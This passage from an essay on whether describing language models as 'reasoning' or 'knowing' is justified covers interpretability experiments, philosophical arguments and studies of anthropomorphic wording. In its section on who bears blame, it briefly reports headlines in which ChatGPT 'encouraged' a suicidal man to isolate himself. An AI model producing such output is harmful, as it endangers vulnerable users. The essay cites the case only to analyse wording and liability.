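A newer method makes it easier to look for intermediate results in many prompts. At each token position, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers that every layer updates. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how a small change to this list $h_\ell$ at layer ℓ affects the final layer, at the same position t or any later position t′. They averaged the effect over positions and 1,000 prompts:

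$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying $h_\ell$ by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual output step ranks words by how strongly the current activity tends to make the model produce them, now or later. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens. They can also swap two words' contributions to the activity, leave everything else unchanged and see what the model does.

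Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such replacements produced the answer that fit the new word in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

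The researchers also tested whether the direction for "ant" already contains some of "6", in which case the exchange would insert the answer directly. They exchanged the answers themselves for comparison. Exchanging the middle steps took effect earlier than exchanging the answers, by about 17 per cent of the network's depth, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then finds the number of legs.

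A model can also compute one thing while writing about something unrelated. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate 3² − 2 while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven", though the output contained only the sentence about the painting.

The most relevant test for the process definition is whether a later operation works on whatever input the researchers supply. They replaced one country, month, animal or number word with another across 16 kinds of question. Replacing France with China, for example, should change the answers about the capital, main language and continent. The answers changed as they should in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the replacement was made at double strength. In the successful trials, the same operation worked on an input it would not otherwise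 have had. This is evidence of a reusable rule, but with so many failures it falls far short of the exact application that Lawrence and Maasch require. The failures may be due as much to the method as to the model, since they were concentrated in cases where the lens had barely detected the original word.

The lens can only show concepts that a single token can express. It lists concepts without showing how they relate, so a list of "spider", "legs" and "eight" could fit more than one thought. Some of its readings make no sense to the researchers. It also misses computation that isn't in a form it can read. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right places, but the lens showed no character counts. The counts appeared only when the researchers asked the model for them or for something that depended on them. A step may therefore have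 taken place even if it doesn't appear in the lens.

Both studies come from the company that makes the models, and outsiders can't repeat the interventions on Claude without access to its parameters. They can apply the method to other models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* sets out to reproduce a small example on an open model.

Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the ten strongest lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. At its strongest, this intervention reduced accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step almost to zero, but barely affected tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it did much less damage when Sonnet 4.5 wrote out its working than when it answered directly. If the written steps had played no part in the calculation, the damage should have been about the same in both cases.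 The researchers think the text held intermediate results that the model would otherwise have had to carry internally. This suggests that at least some of the text was part of the computation on these problems, but finding out which parts would require testing each step.

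## Arguments against and for cognitive vocabulary

Researchers can agree on the results of every experiment on intermediate tokens and still disagree about whether to write "the model reasons". Some critics think the sentence is false. Others accept that it is true in a technical sense, but object that readers take it to mean more, or that it makes them forget the company that built the model. Defenders of the wording also have several separate arguments, so answering one may not answer the others.

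### Wishful mnemonics

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised colleagues for giving hopeful names to the parts of their programs. He called these names "wishful mnemonics", and *wishful mnemonics* (2023) recounts how Melanie Mitchell, another AI researcher, later listed them among the fallacies in thinking about AI. The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Nanna Inie quote McDermott's main example in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026). A researcher calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND. McDermott's objection comes down to this:

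1. Renaming part of a program doesn't change what the program computes.
2. If the program understands anything, that is because of what it computes.
3. So the name UNDERSTAND is no evidence that the program understands.

McDermott advised the researcher to call the loop G0034 and see whether he could still convince anyone that it implemented part of understanding. *Truly Part of You* gives another of his examples, a program that records that happiness is a state of mind by linking the labels HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND. Renaming the second label G1073 doesn't change how the program works, but nobody is impressed by a program that records that happiness is a G1073.

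The argument is sound for labels in code, but prompts are different because a language model takes their words as input. Kojima and colleagues found in 2022 that models did better on reasoning tasks when the prompt told them to think step by step, so changing that wording can change what the model computes. The improvement is evidence about what the model can do, but the use of the word "think" in the prompt is not.

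McDermott's test, which replaces a cognitive term with a meaningless label such as G0034, can also support using the term. Zhang and colleagues' model solved longer problems than any it had trained on, and anyone who considered this evidence of reasoning can still do so if the model is called G0034. The test gives less support to the term "thinking budget", because a "G0034 budget" is just a limit on the number of tokens.

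Edsger Dijkstra wanted programmers to give up anthropomorphic language altogether. In *On anthropomorphism in science* (1985), a talk to a group of philosophers, he complained that anthropomorphism was so common in computing that many of his colleagues didn't see the harm in it. He thought that programmers who say a program "wants" or "knows" something begin to imagine themselves inside it, following its steps one at a time, when they should be proving things about the program as a whole. This advice is hard to apply to language models because nobody can yet prove much about a whole model, and following its steps is one of the few ways to learn how it works.

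Dijkstra also disliked the word "memory" for a computer's store, but that word has turned out to be harmless. Nobody expects a laptop with more memory to recall experiences as a person does. "Reasoning" could become harmless too, although a reasoning model can write pages that look like somebody working on a problem, while a laptop's memory never produces text about how it remembers things.

### What "knows" and "reasons" imply

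Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, made a different objection. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he imagines that Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and Bob says he thinks it's Burundi. A simple chatbot called BOT gives the same answer. Alice might say that both of them knew, but Shanahan thinks the word does different work in the two cases:

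1. When we say that a person knows something, we take it for granted that they can check it against the world, change their mind, and tell others on purpose.
2. A language model by itself can't do these things, because it only generates likely continuations of text.
3. So anyone who says that the model knows something, and means this as they would of a person, implies something false.

Shanahan does not object to saying that a phone "thinks we're in the car park", since nobody takes the phrase literally. He worries more about language models because their output is so convincing that people may start to take such phrases literally. He also distinguishes the model from the larger system around it, and argues that a system that checked its statements against the world and corrected them would come closer to having beliefs.

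Shanahan finds it harder to decide whether models reason. Logic doesn't depend on what the premises are about. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, and one can work this out without ever having encountered a squirgle. A model's lack of contact with the world is therefore no objection to saying that it reasons. Shanahan questions whether we can trust the steps. We can trust a theorem prover because its computation has the same structure as the logic. To trust a language model in the same way, he says, researchers would have to examine its inner workings and find a mechanism of this kind.

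Lindsey and colleagues made a start on this with Claude, but their tracing worked for too few prompts to meet Shanahan's standard.

His second premise fits reasoning models less well. Shanahan suggests translating every question to a model into a question about text. Someone who asks BOT about Rwanda is really asking which words are likely to come next and, if the model was trained on human ratings, which of those words the raters would approve of. Translated the same way, a question to a reasoning model asks which text is likely to end in a correct answer. Answering that well requires some sensitivity to what is correct. The program that checks answers during training supplies part of the outside standard that Shanahan found lacking in BOT, though only for questions that a program can check. His premise still holds for much else that we assume about Bob, such as that he wants Alice to know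 the answer.

### A broad claim with a narrow defence

"Reasoning" can mislead people even when the speaker has a definition. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni examine AI terms that are polysemous, meaning that they have several related senses. They coin the word "glosslighting" for using a technical term in a way that brings its familiar meaning to mind, while keeping the option of retreating to the technical one. Applied to "reasoning", their argument goes as follows:

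1. In research papers, "reasoning" often means little more than text before an answer, or the higher scores that come with it. In ordinary life it means much more.
2. Most people outside the field hear the ordinary meaning.
3. Researchers and companies can foresee this, and they gain attention and money from it.
4. When somebody challenges them, they can say that they only meant the technical sense.
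5. So they benefit from a claim that they never have to defend.

LaCroix and colleagues give the example of a 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues on chain-of-thought prompting. In the text, Wei and colleagues leave open whether the network is "actually reasoning", but in the title they claim that the prompts elicit reasoning. Another example is "enable_thinking", a setting for some recent models that makes the output longer. LaCroix and colleagues trace this use of cognitive vocabulary to 1955, when John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" partly to attract funding for a summer workshop.

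On their account, speakers do this whenever they could have foreseen the misunderstanding and chosen another word, even if they didn't mean to mislead anyone. They also think scare quotes and footnotes don't remove the responsibility, because readers will misunderstand anyway.

The title is a good example, since far more people see a title than read the caveat inside. The argument is weaker against writers who define the word and keep to the definition, as Lawrence and Maasch do. LaCroix and colleagues themselves accept that sciences normally start with everyday words and make them more precise, and that shared metaphors can be productive. Ideas about reward and learning passed from psychology into computing and then helped neuroscientists explain what dopamine neurons do.

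Their list of suspect terms is also very long. It includes "agent", "alignment", "hallucination" and "bias". It even includes "language model", on the grounds that outsiders may think such a system captures meaning. If the objection applies to nearly every term in the field, it gives little reason to single out "reasoning".

Sceptics can also make a broad claim and defend only a narrow version of it, which understates what models can do. A columnist might write that models "only predict the next word", leading readers to conclude that models can't do mathematics. When somebody points to a machine-checked proof written by a model, the columnist replies that the phrase only described the form of the output.

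### Who did it

In *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone* (2026), Kara Williams and Mayu Tobin-Miyaji of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, argue that humanlike descriptions of chatbots help companies avoid blame. Bender and Inie make a similar case. For example, if a model used by a hospital recommended a dangerous dose, a newspaper might report that "the model reasoned that the dose was safe".

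1. Readers tend to blame whoever a sentence presents as acting.
2. This sentence presents the model as acting and leaves out the company that sold it and the hospital that used it.
3. So readers are less likely to ask what the company and the hospital did.
4. But only people and organisations can pay damages or fix the product.
5. So the sentence protects those who are responsible.

Williams and Tobin-Miyaji collect headlines of this kind, including one in which ChatGPT "encouraged" a suicidal man to isolate himself. Companies such as OpenAI and Character.ai face lawsuits over deaths after chatbot use, so it matters who the public thinks acted. EPIC wants the law to treat chatbots as products and has published a model bill that would do so.

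The argument is right that such sentences leave out the company, but cognitive vocabulary isn't the cause. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji recommend writing that a chatbot "produced inconsistent outputs" instead of saying that it changed its mind, but the chatbot is still the subject and the company is still missing. One of Bender and Inie's own examples of bad wording, that AI systems "need more and more power every year", has no mental verb, since "need" is used here as it would be for any electrical appliance. By contrast, "the company sold a model that reasons badly about doses, and the hospital didn't check it" uses the word "reasons" and identifies both the company and the hospital.

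Calling something an agent doesn't have to excuse its owner. A dog decides to bite the postman, but in many places the owner is still liable. If a company knows that its product can plan, it arguably has more reason to restrict what the product can do. Experiments could test how far readers actually shift blame from companies to models.

### Human analogies in research

Anthropomorphic language may also harm research itself. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2026), Lujain Ibrahim and Myra Cheng examine five assumptions underlying this language that they think researchers have carried over from humans to LLMs.

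| Stage | Assumption | What it has helped produce | What researchers could also try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Humanlike methods work best for models | Written working before an answer | Models that read raw bytes, or work through a problem without words |
| Alignment (making models safe and helpful) | Models should reason about human values and apply them | Training on people's preferences | Methods from control engineering, or direct changes to a model's internal activity |
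| Evaluation | Tests made for people suit models | Scores on exams and multiple-choice questions | Tests built around failures specific to models, or around real use |
| Explaining behaviour | Output that looks human deserves human motives and judgments | Research on "hallucination" and "deception" | Descriptions without motives, or accounts of output as simulation |
| Use | Talking to a model is like talking to a person | Chat interfaces | Structured forms, and interfaces that reflect what the system can do |

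For "the model reasons", the argument would be:

1. Researchers who think of a model as a reasoner try to make it reason as people do.
2. The methods that suit people may not be the best ones for a model.
3. So these researchers may overlook better methods.

Ibrahim and Cheng support this with work by Hao and colleagues, who skip the written steps by feeding the model's final internal state straight back in as the next input, without first turning it into a word. Ibrahim and Cheng also cite tokenisation, saying that the usual way of cutting text into tokens follows human intuition about meaningful units. But Keller and Eisenmann show that a common tokeniser cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", which no person would do, so this example doesn't help Ibrahim and Cheng's case.

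The example from Hao and colleagues is better. They still describe their method as a way for models to reason, but using the word evidently didn't keep them from dropping the human analogy. Ibrahim and Cheng credit such analogies with real advances and want researchers to use other approaches alongside them. That is sensible advice, and a researcher can follow it and still write "the model reasons". The assumption about evaluation probably does the most harm, since a model may have been trained on the answers.

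### The intentional stance

Chess players often say that a program wants to protect its queen. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended this way of talking, which he called the intentional stance. One treats the system as if it had beliefs and goals, then predicts that it will do whatever would be rational given those beliefs and goals. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, review this idea and its limits. As a defence of cognitive vocabulary, it runs roughly as follows:

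1. We may describe a system in whatever terms best predict its behaviour for a reasonable effort.
2. For some systems, mental terms predict better than any other description we can manage.
3. Language models are among these systems.
4. So we may describe language models in mental terms.

Cognitive descriptions should be judged against the alternatives. "It turns the heating on below 20 degrees" predicts as much about a thermostat as "it wants the room to be at 20 degrees." But no opponent can work through the millions of positions a strong chess program examines, so "it wants to protect its queen" may be the best way to predict its moves during a game.

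Researchers can test the third premise. The description "GPT-4 reasons about arithmetic" implies that GPT-4 will add correctly in base 9 once it has the rule. In Wu, Qiu and colleagues' tests, it got most of these sums wrong without worked examples, so a forecaster relying on the description would usually have been wrong. With 16 examples in the prompt, the same forecast would usually have been right. By Dennett's standard, then, whether the description is justified can depend on the prompt, even for the same model and task.

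Predicting a system's behavior well also doesn't reveal how it works inside. Block's lookup machine would reply sensibly to everything, and nobody could search its table by hand, so the best way to predict its replies would be to treat it as a sensible person. Freire and colleagues describe the intentional stance as a practical strategy that assumes nothing about what the system really is. Interpretivists go further and hold that having beliefs just is being interpretable in this way. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects that interpretivism credits artificial systems with too many mental states. Block's machine would be a difficult case for interpretivists, because their view implies that it has beliefs.

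Evidence from inside a model might eventually support such descriptions. The Decoder reports that the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes finding a concept in a model, such as "bridge", from finding an attitude to a whole statement, such as the belief that the bridge is red or the desire to win. The Jacobian lens finds only concepts. If researchers could identify such attitudes, they could compare the beliefs and desires people attribute to a model under the intentional stance with what the model computes.

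### Functional terms and experience

A computer used to be a person who did calculations for a living. Engineers then applied the verb "calculate" to machines, and hardly anyone now thinks it implies that a machine gets bored. One can defend "reason" in the same way:

1. A functional term applies to anything that does a certain job, whatever it is made of.
2. We can define "reason" functionally, for example as deriving new conclusions from given information by rules.
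3. This definition doesn't mention experience.
4. So "the model reasons", in this sense, implies nothing about experience.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein take a similar approach even to beliefs, desires and intentions. They ask whether language models have internal representations and whether they have dispositions to act. Researchers can investigate both questions without first deciding whether a model feels anything.

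The conclusion follows, but people read more than experience into "reasons". A user may also infer that the model will notice an absurd result, or that it will use the same method on a similar problem. These are claims about function, and they may be false. The model that subtracted five small kiwis from a total would have disappointed such a user whether or not it had feelings. So adding "of course I don't mean that it's conscious" rules out one misunderstanding but leaves the more practical ones.

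Everyone agrees on how to check a sum, so everyone knows what it means to say that a machine "calculates". But "reason" has several functional definitions, and the same system can meet one and fail another. The defence therefore works only if the speaker says which definition they are using.

### Double standards

Critics often cite a model's mistake as proof that it doesn't reason. Defenders reply that people make similar mistakes:

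1. Critics say that a model doesn't reason because it makes a certain kind of mistake.
2. People make the same kind of mistake.
3. Nobody concludes that people don't reason.
4. So this kind of mistake doesn't by itself show that the model doesn't reason.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner has argued that sceptics tend to compare machines with a flattering picture of human thought. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two forms of what they call anthropocentric bias. One is to overlook an obstacle unrelated to the ability in question, such as an output limit that stops a model from finishing. The other is to dismiss a working method because it differs from the one people use.

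Keller and Eisenmann describe a case that fits the first form. Psychologists use stories to test whether children understand false beliefs. In one, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", so a person who finds it closed should expect chocolate. When Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 often answered as if the person could not see the popcorn. Pi and colleagues found that many such errors, which had looked like recall of the original story, disappeared when the prompt spelled out what the change implied, for instance that people can see through a transparent bag. The errors apparently came more from missing a fact about bags than from lacking the idea of a belief.

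A user may still care about the failure, since an adult wouldn't need this explained. Successes can also come from unsuitable tests. The original stories were probably in GPT-4's training data, so a high score on them may be as misleading as a low score on the altered ones.

The same mistake can justify different conclusions about a person and a model, because we know much more about people. Defenders of cognitive vocabulary sometimes overlook this when they argue that we should judge both in the same way. Suppose a system that reasons has a 0.6 probability of failing a difficult logic puzzle, and a system that doesn't has a 0.9 probability. By Bayes' rule, a failure multiplies the odds that the system reasons by 0.6/0.9, or two thirds. If we start out 99 per cent sure that an adult can reason, the failure lowers that probability only to about 98.5 per cent, and we attribute the failure to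 the puzzle's difficulty. If we start at 50 per cent for a new model, the same failure lowers the probability to 40 per cent, and we become more doubtful that the model can reason.

Both calculations treat the failure the same way, so there is no double standard. Counting a failure heavily against models and lightly against people would be a double standard only if there were no reason to think the probabilities differ. Without results from people, nobody can work out the ratio for the kiwi questions.

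### "It just predicts the next word"

People who avoid cognitive vocabulary often say a model is only autocomplete. The psychologist Zhicheng Lin argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) that such phrases mislead as much as talk of artificial minds does.

1. "Predicts the next word" describes a training objective and the form of the output.
2. Very different computations can meet the same objective.
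3. So the phrase doesn't tell us which computation a model carries out.
4. So it can't show that the model doesn't reason.

An experiment that Freire and colleagues describe supports the second premise. Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-style model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They found that it had developed an internal representation of the board, and that altering this representation changed the model's predictions. The training objective didn't require the model to represent the board, but doing so helped it predict moves. Similarly, natural selection favours whatever leaves more offspring, but that doesn't mean a person playing chess is only reproducing.

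Lin grants that each of these phrases contains some truth and notes that several began as narrower claims. "Stochastic parrots" was shorthand for a broad criticism of very large models, including where their data came from and the harm that humanlike text can do. Freire and colleagues add that the phrase was never meant to deny that models learn internal structure. They connect it with a thought experiment by Bender and Alexander Koller, in which a very intelligent octopus listens in on two stranded people and learns to imitate one of them. The octopus fails when a good reply depends on things it has never seen. This argument is about meaning, and the octopus might still be excellent at logic, as Shanahan's squirgles suggest.

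Deflationary phrases also cause practical problems. According to Lin, someone who thinks of a system as autocomplete may overlook what it can do once it has tools and can act on the results. He also examines the rules that SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science set for authors, which state that language models can't replicate human creative and critical thinking. Lin objects that this treats thinking as all or nothing. He would ask which tasks the publishers have in mind and how reliably a given system does them.

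Williams and Tobin-Miyaji make the same kind of inference when they argue that chatbots can't understand anything because they only output likely words. Their case for holding companies liable would be stronger without this premise, which it doesn't need because a company is responsible for a dangerous product however clever the product is.

None of this shows that models do reason. Freire and colleagues warn that even when researchers can read information out of a network, the network may not use it, which is why the changed predictions in the Othello experiment matter. Keller and Eisenmann reject simple dismissals of AI cognition but insist that models differ from people. Lin suggests treating models as simulators of discourse and task performance. That description needs care too, because simulating addition produces a real sum, but simulating a storm doesn't produce real rain. Under a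 functional definition, reasoning is like addition, but people who think reasoning requires a living body will see it as more like the storm.

### Chalmers's "quasi-" attitudes

Chalmers (2026), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, proposes a vocabulary that doesn't take sides on whether models really have beliefs. It describes the systems people talk to as "at least quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires". A system has a quasi-belief if people can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the corresponding belief. An earlier essay, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), notes that interpretivists define belief itself this way. Chalmers, however, only stipulates what "quasi-belief" means and makes no claim about what beliefs are. One can then say that Claude quasi-believes in the importance of animal welfare and leave open whether it really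 believes anything.

One can extend the idea to say that a model quasi-reasons if people can interpret its behaviour as reasoning. A model that correctly works out how much Janet makes from her eggs would qualify, as would Block's machine and a perfect reasoning zombie. The word is therefore useful for discussing a model's behaviour without getting into philosophy, but it doesn't help someone find out whether the answer came from the steps.

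It also needs a standard for how well the interpretation has to fit. The one response that set up the right expression and then got $26 could have come from a reasoner who slipped or from a system that copied the form of a solution. A hundred answers to altered questions would begin to show which interpretation fits better, so anyone who claims that a model quasi-reasons should specify which behaviour the claim covers.

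Readers may also take "quasi" to mean "not really", although Chalmers's "at least" allows for real beliefs. Similar compromises have satisfied neither side. Freire and colleagues report that Yildirim and Paul credited models with "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections that support useful predictions. Goddu and colleagues replied that models don't know anything in the human sense, and that crediting them with even part of human knowledge is dangerous because it hides their limits.

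### Facts, words and consequences

If researchers traced a model completely and found that it applied modus ponens exactly, whatever the premises were about, Shanahan would have the mechanism he asked for and would lose his main objection to the word "reasons". McDermott would also have the evidence he demanded beyond the name. So their dispute with people who already say that models reason is largely about facts, and experiments can settle it, at least for particular models and kinds of problem.

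The same discovery might not persuade Bender and Inie, who write that even flawless performance of a task we associate with intelligence doesn't make a system intelligent. Freire and colleagues also describe critics who hold that human reasoning depends on having a body and taking part in shared practices. Such a critic and a functionalist could agree about every step of a traced computation and still disagree about whether to call it reasoning, because they mean different things by the word. Shanahan treats the question of whether a system "really" has some property as the question of whether we still want to use the word once we know more about the system. Two people may answer that differently without either being mistaken about the model.

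Suppose experiments found that the sentence "the model reasons" did no harm, because readers trusted the model no more and blamed the company no less than they did after a neutral description. LaCroix and colleagues would lose much of their case, and so would Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, even if the model didn't reason at all. If the experiments found serious harm, these critics would have grounds to object to the sentence even if it were true.

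Lin is concerned about consequences too, but he considers the errors of both overestimating and underestimating a model. A doctor may trust a model with a dose because it "reasons", and a security official may ignore a dangerous ability because the model is "only autocomplete". Which mistake is worse depends on the reader and the decision they face, so the best wording for a hospital may not be the best for a security agency, even when both use the same model.

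## How common anthropomorphic language is and what it does to readers

Critics of cognitive vocabulary think it misleads readers, and Lin thinks phrases like "only autocomplete" do too. Both claims are about readers, so analysing the words alone can't settle them. Researchers have counted how often writers describe AI systems in human terms, and some have tested whether such descriptions change what people trust.

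### Counting with pronouns

English speakers usually call a person "he" or "she" and a thing "it". Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, used this habit to measure how far a sentence presents a machine as a person. Their software removes the machine's name from the sentence. It then uses RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in missing words, to estimate how likely each pronoun is to fill the gap. The score is

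$$A = \log \frac{P(\text{he}) + P(\text{she}) + P(\text{him}) + P(\text{her})}{P(\text{it}) + P(\text{its})}$$

A score of 0 means human and non-human pronouns are equally likely. The score uses a natural logarithm, so a score of 1 means human pronouns are about 2.7 times as likely as non-human ones.

One of their examples is "The machine learning model will start to become aware of the visual world." With the subject blanked out, it reads "___ will start to become aware of the visual world", which could describe a baby. If RoBERTa gave the human pronouns a total probability of 0.3 and the non-human ones 0.1, the score would be log 3, or about 1.1. In "We tested ___ on three datasets", "it" fits much better, and probabilities of 0.01 and 0.2 would give a score of about −3. Most sentences about software resemble the second example. The average score in a random sample was −3.28, which corresponds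 to "it" being about 27 times as likely as "he" or "she".

To check the measure, two of the researchers labelled 400 sentences without seeing the scores. Sentences they considered anthropomorphic were significantly more likely to have above-average scores. The score therefore partly matches human judgment, but it can be wrong about many individual sentences.

Lonke, Bloem and Sommerauer (2025), in *AnthroSet*, independently tested AnthroScore on 600 sentences from AI research, about half of which they had labelled anthropomorphic. They counted a sentence as flagged if it scored above 1, and very few did. One reason is that AnthroScore's software removes the whole phrase that contains the machine's name. In a sentence about how "ChatGPT's cognitive abilities" help chemists design drugs, it removes "cognitive" along with "ChatGPT". AnthroScore caught only 2 per cent of phrases of this type,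 so it would probably miss most mentions of a model's "reasoning abilities" too.

People also find the task hard. When other linguists relabelled part of the collection, their agreement with the first annotator was only 0.39 in one batch and 0.22 in another, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.92 and 0.60 when Lonke and colleagues left out sentences that either annotator had marked as inconclusive.

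### The rise in research abstracts

Cheng and colleagues scored sentences from about 600,000 computer science and statistics abstracts for anthropomorphism. The average score rose between 2007 and 2023, and papers about language models scored higher than others.

Ibrahim and Cheng extended the count to 158,847 newer computer science abstracts, posted on the preprint server arXiv in 2023 and 2024. They used a simpler rule, which counts an abstract as anthropomorphic if at least one of its sentences about a system, network or model scores above 0. According to their text, the share of anthropomorphic abstracts rose from 34 to 40 per cent over those two years, and from over 40 to 48 per cent among papers that mention large language models.

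These figures don't match the paper's graph of the trend, whose vertical axis is labelled only from 12 to 30 per cent. The caption may explain part of the difference, because it describes abstracts with more than one anthropomorphic sentence, which would be rarer. But the same caption covers a second graph, of computational linguistics papers, whose values do fit the rise given in the text, from 5 per cent in 2007 to 11 per cent in 2022.

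Computational linguistics had the highest average score of the large fields that Cheng and colleagues compared, so it would be odd if 11 per cent of its abstracts were anthropomorphic in 2022 and 34 per cent of all computer science abstracts were in January 2023. The two collections do differ in other ways, however. Both the text and the graph's caption report a rise, so the direction of the trend is more certain than its level.

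Even the rise has more than one possible explanation. If each relevant sentence has a 10 per cent chance of scoring above 0, independently of the others, the share of abstracts with at least one such sentence is

$$1 - 0.9^4 \approx 0.34 \qquad 1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41$$

for abstracts with four and five relevant sentences. The reported increase could therefore come from authors mentioning their models once more per abstract, without describing them in more human terms. Ibrahim and Cheng don't report how many relevant sentences the abstracts contain.

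The verbs in high-scoring sentences suggest another explanation for the trend. Ibrahim and Cheng list the 20 verbs most typical of these sentences, which include "understand" and "mislead" but also "train", "prompt" and "achieve". One can train or prompt a person, so "it" is less dominant in such sentences, but a researcher who writes "we prompt the model" is only describing a procedure. More papers about prompting would therefore raise the count. Neither "think" nor "reason" is on the list, so we can infer little about those two words from the trend.

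A high score also doesn't show that the author believes anything false. One of Cheng and colleagues' high-scoring examples is "Large language models don't actually think and tend to make elementary mistakes". Its author denies that models think, but the sentence would still sound natural about a person. Papers on ethics have some of the highest rates in Ibrahim and Cheng's count, perhaps partly because authors who object to human-like descriptions have to mention them. The score doesn't show what readers believe either. A programmer who reads that a model "learns" may think only of adjustments to its parameters.

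### Mental verbs in the news

Cheng and colleagues also scored the headlines and opening lines of 13,719 news articles that cited research papers. These scored higher than the papers' abstracts, but their scores did not rise significantly over time.

A study at Iowa State University seems to point the other way. Jeanine Aune, Jo Mackiewicz and two colleagues examined how news writers use mental verbs with "AI" and "ChatGPT". News From The States reported that the researchers were surprised to find that writers did not typically describe AI in human terms. In context, even "learns" did not always present the technology as a person. Digital Journal described a spectrum of uses, from stating simple requirements to hinting at human traits. For example, "AI needs large amounts of data" states a requirement, much like "the car needs petrol".

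The two results are compatible, because headlines can score higher than abstracts and still mostly present machines as things. The studies also looked for different words. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, the verbs most typical of high-scoring news sentences were "say", "hire", "beat", "encounter" and "fool". So a headline about a program that beat a human champion could raise AnthroScore without containing a verb like "think" or "know". Headlines may also use livelier language than the articles below them.

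Lonke and colleagues cite a count by Shardlow and others, who hand-labelled 4,340 sentences from news articles and computational linguistics abstracts. Only 3.7 per cent were explicitly anthropomorphic. Another 19.3 per cent were ambiguous, meaning that a specialist would recognise a metaphor but a lay reader might infer human characteristics. Together, the two categories make up 23 per cent of the sentences. Researchers have to test lay readers to find out whether they misunderstand the ambiguous ones.

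How often anthropomorphic language appears may also not show how much it influences readers. In a passage quoted by SciTechDaily, the Iowa State researchers suggested that future work could examine whether infrequent usage has "an outsized effect" on how people think about AI.

### Changing only the description

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, tested the effect of wording on 954 participants. They invented eight pairs of products, such as two drones or two health apps, and wrote two short descriptions of each product, one in human terms and one without them. Each participant saw both products in a pair, with one picked at random to be described in human terms. Participants then chose the product they would be more likely to trust for their own use, or the one they thought would give its users better output. Some answered both questions.

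Overall, the participants were no more likely to choose the products described in human terms. The study was large enough to make this null result informative. About 640 people answered the question about their own use, making some 5,100 choices in total. If those choices were independent, the study would have had about an 80% chance of detecting an average preference of 52 to 48.

An average can hide effects that differ by type of wording. Inie and colleagues distinguished four types, which present the machine as something that thinks or knows, as something that acts, as something with biological parts such as neurons, or as something that communicates. Only the first covers "thinks" and "reasons". In the first of their two studies, they used it for two pairs of products, and there the human-like description did have an advantage:

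| Question | Chose the product described as thinking or knowing | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Which would you trust for your own use? | 363 of 642 (56.5%) | 0.001 |
| Which would give its users better output? | 353 of 642 (55.0%) | 0.012 |

One of these pairs was two recommendation systems, re-Commender and IntelliTrade. When re-Commender had the human-like description, 74 per cent of participants trusted it more than IntelliTrade. When IntelliTrade had the human-like description, 58 per cent still trusted re-Commender more. The wording changed the result by 16 percentage points, but most participants favoured re-Commender either way.

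This study tested four types of wording on two questions, so it had eight chances to produce a significant result by luck. A common correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by eight, giving about 0.006. The result for participants' own use passes this stricter test, but the result for better output doesn't. The effect might also depend on the products. In their second study, Inie and colleagues moved the thinking and knowing descriptions to tutoring apps and shopping assistants so that they wouldn't rely too much on one set of pairings. They conclude that the combination of product and type of wording appears to matter more than human-like wording in general.

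The design also limits what the experiment can show about trust. Participants had to choose one of two products, so someone who trusted neither still counted as preferring one. Some described their choice as the lesser of two evils. Participants never used the products, so the experiment couldn't show whether the descriptions would have led anyone to rely on a wrong answer.

### Showing people the intermediate tokens

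Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether people accept wrong answers. They recruited 125 high-school graduates and gave each eight problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from DeepSeek's R1, four right and four wrong. The participants knew some mathematics, physics and chemistry but could seldom solve such problems, and they earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

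The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only R1's answers. Each of the others also saw either R1's intermediate tokens, a summary of those tokens, another model's after-the-fact argument for the answer, or arguments for and against the answer.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
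|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Intermediate tokens | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the tokens | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

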